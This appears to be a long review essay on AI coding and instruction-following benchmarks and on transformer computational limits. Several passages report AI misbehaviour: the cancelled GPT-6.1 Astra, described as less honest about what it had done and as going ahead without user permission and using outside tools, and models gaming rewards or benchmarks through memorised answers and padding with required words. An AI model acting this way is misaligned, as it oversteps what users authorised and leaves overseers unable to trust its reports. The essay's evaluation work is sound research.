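*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a function called LOG_WARNING to a C++ project and use it for every warning message. When a message had several lines, the model sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is correct, so a test of it can't detect the problem. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these messages will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen.

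### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of software skill after its release in August 2024. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of a reported problem, and must fix the problem without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail until the problem is fixed, and others check that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

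The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Many had tests that were too strict, such as one that required a function named get_annotation when the task description never mentioned that name. Other tests covered more than the task asked for, such as three faults in a function when the description gave only one.

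Models had also seen some of the answers in training, because the projects are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Strict tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the two effects partly offset each other. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. Yet Claude Fable 5 later scored 93.9%, according to the software vendor CodingFleet, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed tasks. Some of those passes may be good guesses about what the original developers did, but memorised answers could also explain them.

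OpenAI at first recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers judged the main fault to be tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete change could pass.

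### Would a maintainer accept the change?

METR first compared test results with code review in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The original human changes for those tasks averaged more than 500 lines. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study in which project maintainers reviewed work on SWE-bench Verified tasks, where the human changes averaged about 17 lines.

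Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written for 95 tasks by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A score of 100% therefore means a model did as well as the original developers.

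Even after this adjustment, approval rates were on average about 24 percentage points lower than test scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

Only part of this gap is about design. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the problem, which are failures of behaviour that the tests missed. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 failed far fewer tests, but many of the additional passes had quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

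METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models could do, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor usually would. But the maintainers had instructions to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier. All five models are also old now.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

FrontierCode tries to turn a maintainer's judgement into a benchmark that can run repeatedly. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched it in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. As Lu and colleagues describe, the grading combines several kinds of check:

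- Ordinary tests check that the change works, and the project's own tools check that it builds and follows the formatting rules.
- The grader runs the model's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes before the fix would not have caught the problem.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch edits that go beyond the task.
- Another model reads the code and judges matters such as readability and fit with the project's conventions.

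The maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a change that failed it. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other attempt scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. A change that works perfectly but edits a forbidden file can score 0%, while one that meets every blocker but is awkward to read might score 80%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, made the tasks larger and the grading stricter. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria test thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both.

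Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Since an attempt can't score above 100%, at least 49.1% of Fable's attempts must have cleared every blocker. The true share is higher if some of those attempts lost points for style, so the score is not the same as the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. Franzen also reports that Fable's highest effort setting, which uses the most computing, cost an average of $44.70 a task and scored lower than the setting below it.

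A score on this benchmark still mixes design with correctness, because many blockers are ordinary tests. The change of version also shows that the measured differences between models depend heavily on the tasks. Eight models from different developers scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth.

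### What happens when the requirements keep changing

A single change reveals little about a design, because many bad decisions cause trouble only when someone builds on them. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models build programs in stages, extending their own code each time. The models never saw the tests, and they didn't see later requirements in advance. One task starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add more programming languages, then searches based on the structure of the code, then automatic corrections. A model that writes Python-specific rules throughout the first version has to redo much of it later.

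The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. GPT-5.5 did best, but it passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at only 14.8% of the stages. No model completed a whole problem.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex:

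mass of a function = (number of independent paths through it) × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with more than 10 paths) / (mass of all functions)

For example, suppose a program has ten functions, each with 25 lines and four paths. Each function has a mass of 4 × 5 = 20, and erosion is zero. A model then adds new features to one function until it has 100 lines and 20 paths. That function's mass is now 20 × 10 = 200, the other nine still total 180, and erosion is 200/380, or 53%. Putting the features in three new functions of ordinary size would have kept erosion at zero.

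Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 human-written projects, the models' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Models told to write clean code produced a better first version, but their code then got worse at the same rate as without the instructions. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers based some of their patterns on wasteful code they had seen models write.

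Newer models did not all follow the same path:

| Model | Stages passing core tests | Stages passing all tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 56.1% | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 60.7% | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
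| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

As OpenAI's models passed more core tests, their code also became tidier. Anthropic's models also passed more core tests, but their code became slightly more eroded and verbose. Better test results can therefore come with either better or worse structure. These findings seem to conflict with other evidence, since Claude models lead on FrontierCode and METR's maintainers preferred Claude's code to GPT-5's. Perhaps GPT models overtook Claude on structure after GPT-5, or perhaps erosion and verbosity aren't what maintainers care about most.

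Two later studies suggest that such measures miss much of what makes code hard to build on. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. They gave a model the same later task twice, once on code with the human developers' earlier changes and once on code with its own. The difference between the two results measures how much harder the model's earlier changes made the later task.

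Across five coding systems and two models, success was 5.6 points lower when the model built on its own code than when it built on the developers' code. Most of this gap came from earlier mistakes. In one case, a model wrote code that split text into lines incorrectly, then failed the next task because it reused that code. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code. Two thirds of the model-written versions used as starting points already failed at least one earlier test. When the earlier code passed all its tests and had not already solved the next task, models did about as well with their own code as with the developers' (2.7 points better, 95% interval −0.5 to 6.1).

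This is good evidence against the idea that working code from a model usually hinders the next model that builds on it. But the human developers' changes had a median of only 17 lines and each sequence was short, so poor overall structure had little chance to cause problems. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) used four benchmarks and four leading models, and also found that building on a model's code lowered later success more often than building on human code. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the effect. The clearest warning sign in the code was a subtle change in the program's behavior. Both studies tested whether models could continue the work, but a tangled program that a model can still extend may be very hard for a person to understand.

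### The large rewrites of 2026

Engineers have used models to rewrite programs far larger than any in these benchmarks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted the original's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Even at one line a second, reading that much would take more than 13 hours a day, so the engineer must have relied mostly on automatic checks.

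GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

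One explanation for the contrast between these projects and the 14.8% score on SlopCodeBench is that the old program already determines what the new one must do. If the request is unclear about an unusual input, a model can run the old program and copy the result. Comparing the two programs' outputs can also reveal mistakes before later work builds on them, and inherited mistakes were the main source of trouble in Pan and colleagues' study. A port can also keep the old program's division into parts, so people have already made many of the design decisions. Models get none of this help on SlopCodeBench, and FrontierCode's requests are deliberately incomplete.

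Benchmark tasks that resemble ports only partly support this explanation. One of the 34 very long tasks in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* is to rewrite git, a widely used tool for tracking changes to code, in Zig. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the whole set, which also includes very different tasks, such as training a weather model. That is higher than its 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, but the two scales aren't comparable.

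Even with a complete specification, difficult tasks evidently still require skill that some models lack. Cognition cites Terminal-Bench 4 as an example of a benchmark with very full instructions. One task is to write a faster replacement for part of an existing Python library, and the grader compares the results directly with the original. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores on this benchmark of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 27.3% for SWE-2, although the same three models were within four points of one another on FrontierCode 1.1.

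A port from Zig to Rust also can't take its whole structure from the old program, because Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks strict rules about which part of a program controls each piece of memory, and Zig has no such rules. But the compiler does give the model another automatic check. The explanation is probably right about why these projects were feasible so early, but nobody has tested it directly. A direct test would give a model the old program in one trial and only a written description of it in another, then ask developers to extend both results. The speed of the rewrites is little evidence of how well they are designed, which will become clearer as people add features that the old programs never had.

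### Slower, or lower from the start?

METR's study gives the most direct comparison over time. The adjusted approval rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, approval rose faster than the test score. METR calls its results weak evidence that approval is improving more slowly.

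Whether approval rose more slowly than test scores also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or relative to each measure's average. METR published the gaps with and without its adjustment for human-written changes. Together, they imply that test scores averaged about 58% and rose by 28 points a year, while adjusted approval averaged about 33% and rose by 18. Approval gained fewer points, but both measures rose by about half their average level each year.

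Results from more recent models are mixed. Between SWE-1.7 and SWE-2, Cognition's own model improved from 42.0% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, but from 37.7% to 73.0% on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. CodingFleet's figures instead show a larger gain on FrontierCode between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The score rose by 15.9 points on the hardest FrontierCode tasks, compared with 11.1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 5.3 on SWE-bench Verified, where it was already close to the maximum.

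A fairer comparison holds the starting model fixed. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving further reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a model already trained heavily for coding. This raised scores by 5.8 points on FrontierCode, 4.5 on DeepSWE, and 4.5 and 5.8 on two versions of Terminal-Bench. In this case, the extra training improved the acceptability of changes about as much as performance on the other tests.

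Language models clearly started out worse at producing acceptable designs than at passing tests, and design was still well behind when METR measured it. The evidence that design is improving more slowly is much weaker, and there is hardly any record of how models handle the structure of large programs over many months of changes.

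## Has reliable instruction-following kept pace?

A model can do the main task well but break an instruction, as with FrontierCode's forbidden files. Models have improved very quickly at meeting explicit constraints that a program can check. There is much less evidence about long conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model that was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task.

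Instruction-following covers several abilities. The simplest is meeting one stated constraint, such as a limit of 200 words. A model that can do this may still fail to meet twenty constraints in one answer, or may meet all twenty at first and stop following some of them forty messages later.

### How small error rates add up

If a model meets each of n constraints with probability p, and its failures are independent, then

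chance of meeting all the constraints = pⁿ

If a model meets each of 20 constraints 98% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of the time. To meet all 20 in 95% of its answers, it would have to meet each one 99.7% of the time.

The model would meet all 20 constraints 98% of the time if its failures all fell in the same answers, and 60% of the time if no two fell in the same answer.

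Some constraints are also much harder than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports success rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on single instructions. The model included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95%, wrote the right number of bullet points 88%, and wrote the right number of sentences 73%. If failures were independent, a request with all four constraints would succeed about 60% of the time. Without the sentence count, the success rate would be 82%.

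### How IFEval checks instructions

The usual test of instruction-following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They listed 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as using no commas, writing at least 400 words or putting the whole answer in double quotation marks. They wrote 541 prompts that each combine an ordinary request with one or more of these instructions.

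Even simple checks can misjudge an answer. If a model is told to end an email with an exact phrase and puts that phrase in bold, a strict comparison fails because of the extra asterisks. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The loose score can accept answers that break the instruction, since one that is slightly too long may pass once a line is removed.

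GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts in 2023. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%, so the test could no longer separate good models from excellent ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Nemotron-4's developer had generated training examples from the test's list of constraints.

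### Unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models can also follow constraints they haven't practised. It attaches constraints of 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

These low scores don't prove overfitting, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be difficult. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they added more of IFEval's constraints to the training data, scores rose on IFEval but changed little on IFBench. Models also did worse on IFEval after training with different number ranges, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20.

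Some of the skill carries over to an unfamiliar test. The researchers trained a small open model, Tülu 3, using reinforcement learning in which a program checked each constraint. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, the familiar test, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, the unfamiliar one. Training removed 59% of the failures on IFEval and 26% on IFBench.

### Thousands of keywords, but only a handful of mixed constraints

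In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (July 2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When the list had all 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Models also tended to include more of the words near the beginning of the list.

Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, repeated the experiment in May 2026. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that three of the original models performed about as before, while the new ones included all 500 words. Arize then lengthened the list to find the new models' limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half the words at 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 dipped once, at 4,000, but still included about 99% at 5,000.

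This is a large gain in a year on the same kind of task, but the score is the share of requested words included, not the share of reports that include them all. A report that scores 99% on 5,000 requested words still omits about 50 of them.

Mixed constraints are far harder. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on short texts with between one and 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that programs could check. The types included exact numbers of paragraphs, sentences in alphabetical order and bans on a letter. These are the results for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models:

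| Model | Prompts with every constraint met | Individual constraints met | Number of constraints at which success on all falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 34.0% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23.2% | 35.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 49.4% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% | 55.6% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 |

GPT-5.5 can include thousands of keywords but usually fails to meet seven mixed constraints. The kind of constraint matters more than the number. A required word needs to appear only once, and nothing the model writes later can undo that. An exact paragraph count or a limit on word length applies to the whole text, so a mistake anywhere breaks it. Across all the models, responses always had the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but averaged only 40% success over the whole test. Compliance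 with a ban on one word, which most sentences would avoid anyway, fell only from 98% to 90%.

Models also follow each constraint less reliably as more are added. On average, they met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each additional constraint multiplied the success rate per constraint by about 0.92. With eight constraints, they met each one 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. That 5.7% is higher than the product rule seems to predict (0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%) because these averages combine strong and weak models. For example, if one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%, their average is 50%, and 0.5⁸ is only 0.4%. But the first meets all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never, which averages about 22%.

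For individual models, failures on different constraints were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.07. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

The table shows that this skill improved very quickly within about half a year, while mathematics was also improving. Neither test covers GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may do better still. Some of the lower scores in Vasileva's test are less certain. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its final answer as requested only 47% of the time, so the program had to grade the whole response in the remaining cases.

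### Does reasoning text crowd out the instructions?

Writing reasoning text first usually helps models solve harder problems, but two studies from 2025 found that it can make them worse at following instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three constraints to 420 mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions. Typical constraints were to answer in lowercase or end with a fixed phrase. The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of its answers. Adding the constraints also lowered its share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

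Fu and colleagues then trained models on mathematics and measured both their mathematics and their instruction-following. After training to imitate long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score rose from 13.6 to 23.1, but the share of prompts on which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. With reinforcement learning, it scored 28.4 in mathematics and met every constraint on 10.5% of prompts. IFEval scores also fell after some of the mathematics training described earlier.

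To test the effect of length, the researchers gave a model with 1.5 billion weights further reinforcement learning with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward.

| Longest response allowed in training | Every constraint met | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3 |
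| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8 |

Higher limits generally improved mathematics and worsened compliance. But the best and worst compliance scores differ by only 20 prompts out of 420, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

The other study, *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), used ordinary writing requests instead of mathematics. It tested models on IFEval with and without an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 out of 14 models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On a second benchmark with more complicated instructions, reasoning lowered every model's score.

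The researchers also read the answers that changed. Reasoning helped with strict formats and unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in an answer required to be entirely in another language.

Both studies suggest that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints. Fu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, because long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. Li and colleagues measured the average attention weight from each token of the answer to the words that state the constraints. The weight was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further in cases where reasoning had caused a failure.

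Part of that fall is arithmetic, because the attention weights from one position always add up to 1. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly, each token gets 1%. After another 400 tokens of reasoning, each gets 0.2%. The reasoning may also repeat the constraint, in which case the model can draw on the copy. The larger fall in failed cases is more informative, but it doesn't show that lower attention caused the failures.

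Studies disagree about whether longer reasoning makes models less likely to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues found lower compliance when models wrote more reasoning text, but models also write more about harder problems, which could explain the pattern. Li and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with and without reasoning and found almost no correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance (between −0.1 and 0.1 for most models). However, the reasoning in their published examples is fairly short, so they could have missed a problem that appears only after thousands of tokens.

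Instructions about the reasoning text itself had even less effect. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models to keep their reasoning to a particular language, format or length, and every model complied in fewer than 25% of cases. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so the models may never have been trained to follow such instructions.

A model can reason and still follow instructions well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which writes reasoning text, did very well with up to 5,000 keywords in Arize's test. With more keywords, it sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report.

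### Instructions spread over a conversation

People rarely state everything they want in one message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) imitates this by splitting a complete instruction into pieces, which a simulated user reveals over several turns. A user might first ask for a function that sorts a list, then mention that the list contains dates, and then add that some dates are missing. A model that answers too early has to guess the rest and revise its guess when the next piece arrives.

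A second turn can also make a task easier. In one version of IFBench, the model first answers a request freely and then rewrites its answer to meet a constraint. After training on single-turn constraints, one small Qwen assistant scored 71.7 on this version, compared with 45.9 when it received the task and constraints together.

*SEQUOR* (2026) tests models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which users keep some constraints throughout and add or replace others. It finds that current models still struggle to follow instructions reliably over such conversations. The product rule suggests why, since a model that follows a constraint in 99% of turns would get through 50 turns without a mistake only 61% of the time. The real rate could be lower because an early mistake stays in the conversation and the model may copy it. Replacing a constraint adds another difficulty because the old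 wording is still in the text and the model has to ignore it.

Agents often receive long instructions before they begin. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected agent instructions averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, and found that models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. At 95% reliability per constraint, a model would meet all 12 only 54% of the time.

Tests of long conversations are too recent and too varied to show whether models are improving at following instructions throughout a conversation as fast as they are within a single answer. Progress within single answers should help, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the instructions that still apply later in a conversation.

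### Unable to comply, or trained to finish?

A model may break an instruction because it can't do what the instruction requires, because it slipped at random, or because its training made finishing the task a stronger habit than respecting the limits it was given. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Repeated attempts can help show whether failures are random slips. If a model meets all the constraints in 13% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed about half the time. In Vasileva's pooled results, success fell from 50% to 13% as roughly three and a half constraints were added, so five independent attempts should have let models handle about three and a half more constraints at a 50% success rate. They handled only one or two more. This suggests that models tended to fail on the same constraints again, but it doesn't show whether the cause was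 inability or habit.

An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that many failures to follow instructions come from habit rather than architecture. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning text, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 59.3% of prompts instead of 43.8%, though its accuracy in mathematics fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The weights and architecture were the same, so the model had been able to comply on many of the prompts where it originally failed. Failures to meet an exact word count may have a different cause, since a model can miscount even when the limit is repeated.

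Training can also make a model favor constraints over the task itself. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded models only for meeting checkable constraints. One model trained this way received a word problem about a flower shop's profits, along with instructions to use certain words, highlight some text and write at least 972 words. It ignored the problem and kept repeating the required words in bold. The trained Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for good answers raised that score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score from 44.6 to 30. The balance between the task and its constraints therefore depends heavily on what developers reward.

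### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model becoming more capable but less obedient. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reports that the company dropped the model, which it had planned to release in October. Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and did worse on "scope authorization", meaning that it went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen slightly short of its safety standard.

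Whether a model stays within its authorised task is harder to test than whether it avoids commas, because users seldom list everything it must not do. GPT-6.1 Astra could probably ask for permission, since a less capable predecessor had done better, so training is a more plausible cause than inability. For example, if an automated training task has no user to answer questions, an attempt that stops to ask might score 0, while one that goes ahead scores 0.6 on average. Training would then make asking rarer, even though a real user might have wanted the model to ask. Whether this happened at OpenAI is unknown.

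The case also shows a bias in public benchmark results. Outside researchers mostly test models that companies release. If companies hold back models that have become worse at following instructions, instruction-following will appear to keep pace with other skills more steadily than it does during development.

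## What can a transformer not compute in one pass, and does that hold these skills back?

A transformer runs the same number of layers for every token it writes, however hard that token is to get right. Some problems need more sequential steps than the layers can provide, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely which ones. Models can get around much of this limit by writing out their reasoning. The limit also doesn't explain well which skills lag, because it should affect mathematics most, and mathematics is not one of them.

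### Why layers limit dependent steps

Two steps are dependent if one needs the result of the other. A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, so a result computed at one position isn't available to the others until the next layer. A model with 60 layers can therefore run about 60 dependent rounds of computation before it produces a token, though each round can include a vast number of separate calculations.

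Sixty rounds are enough for a very long chain if the steps can be regrouped. For example, a network could add 1,000 numbers within ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But nobody knows a general shortcut for a long spreadsheet in which each formula can combine earlier cells in any way.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this intuition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assumed that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input length. This is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million tokens is about 20 and real models use 16 or 32 bits. Under this assumption, they proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

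TC0 is a class of problems defined by circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of them are "yes". A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it for inputs of every length using a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially, for example as n² or n³ for an input of length n. Counting and majority votes are easy for these circuits.

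The theorem rules out tasks for transformers only if some problems lie outside TC0. Most theorists believe, but nobody has proved, that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose gates take only two inputs but whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved even the much weaker claim that some problem a computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

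AI may soon settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. None of the 40 groups of results on theoretical computer science in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has a title about separating the two, but AI systems have since proved other limits on computation that specialists had failed to prove for decades. They have also overturned a well-known conjecture about how long certain hard problems take to solve. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted this conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

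### Five people swapping rooms

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eli are in rooms 1 to 5, and pairs of them keep swapping rooms. If Ana swaps with Ben and then Ben swaps with Cal, Ana ends in room 2, Ben in room 3 and Cal in room 1. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, Ana ends in room 3, Ben in room 1 and Cal in room 2. Counting how often each pair swapped is therefore not enough to work out who is in which room. By contrast, if a light starts off, counting the flips of its switch is enough to work out whether it is on after a series of flips.

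Tracking the arrangement of five objects is difficult because it requires applying many changes in order. Remembering the current arrangement is easy, since there are only 120 possibilities. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that this task is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can do it in one pass for sequences of every length. With four objects or fewer, the task breaks down into a series of counting problems, which TC0 circuits can solve.

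This limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any real one. According to *T^2MLR* (2026), the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn combines swaps in pairs, then combines the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. It needs about log₂ N layers for N swaps, or about ten layers for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Many large models have more layers than that, so the theorem doesn't rule out their tracking a million swaps in one pass.

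Writing the arrangement after every swap removes the limit. To produce the next arrangement, the model only has to find the last one, find the next swap and exchange two names. The work for each token stays about the same whether there are ten swaps or ten thousand.

### How much reasoning text adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of tokens it writes before answering. If that number grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can track room swaps and any other system with a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

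The proof rests on two comparisons. If t is the number of reasoning tokens and n the input length, then

problems solvable in t computer steps ⊆ problems solvable with t reasoning tokens ⊆ problems solvable in about t² + n² computer steps

where ⊆ means that every problem in the group on the left also belongs to the group on the right. For the left half, the transformer imitates a simple computer and writes one token for each of its steps. The written tokens serve as memory. To find out what a memory cell contains, attention looks back to the last time the imagined computer visited that cell. For the right half, an ordinary computer imitates the transformer, and it needs about t² + n² steps because every new token can draw on all the earlier ones. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), published in November, still takes these bounds as its starting point.

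A polynomial amount of reasoning can still take too long to be practical. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million tokens, which would take about three hours to write at 100 tokens a second, and n³ is a billion, which would take about four months. The construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network.

More importantly, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them or that a model trained on ordinary text will write down the right intermediate results.

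### What models learn to track

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) reports failures on a problem far below any theoretical limit. A Qwen model with 27 billion weights had to combine two rearrangements of five items. It was right 3 times out of 100 without visible reasoning, and 96 times out of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. Without those steps, it usually copied the latest rearrangement as its answer. Two steps should fit easily into such a large network, so depth is an unlikely explanation for the failures.

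Reasoning text did not make the model reliable at every length. It solved every test with 32 rearrangements, but with 256 it got the whole sequence right in only one of four tests.

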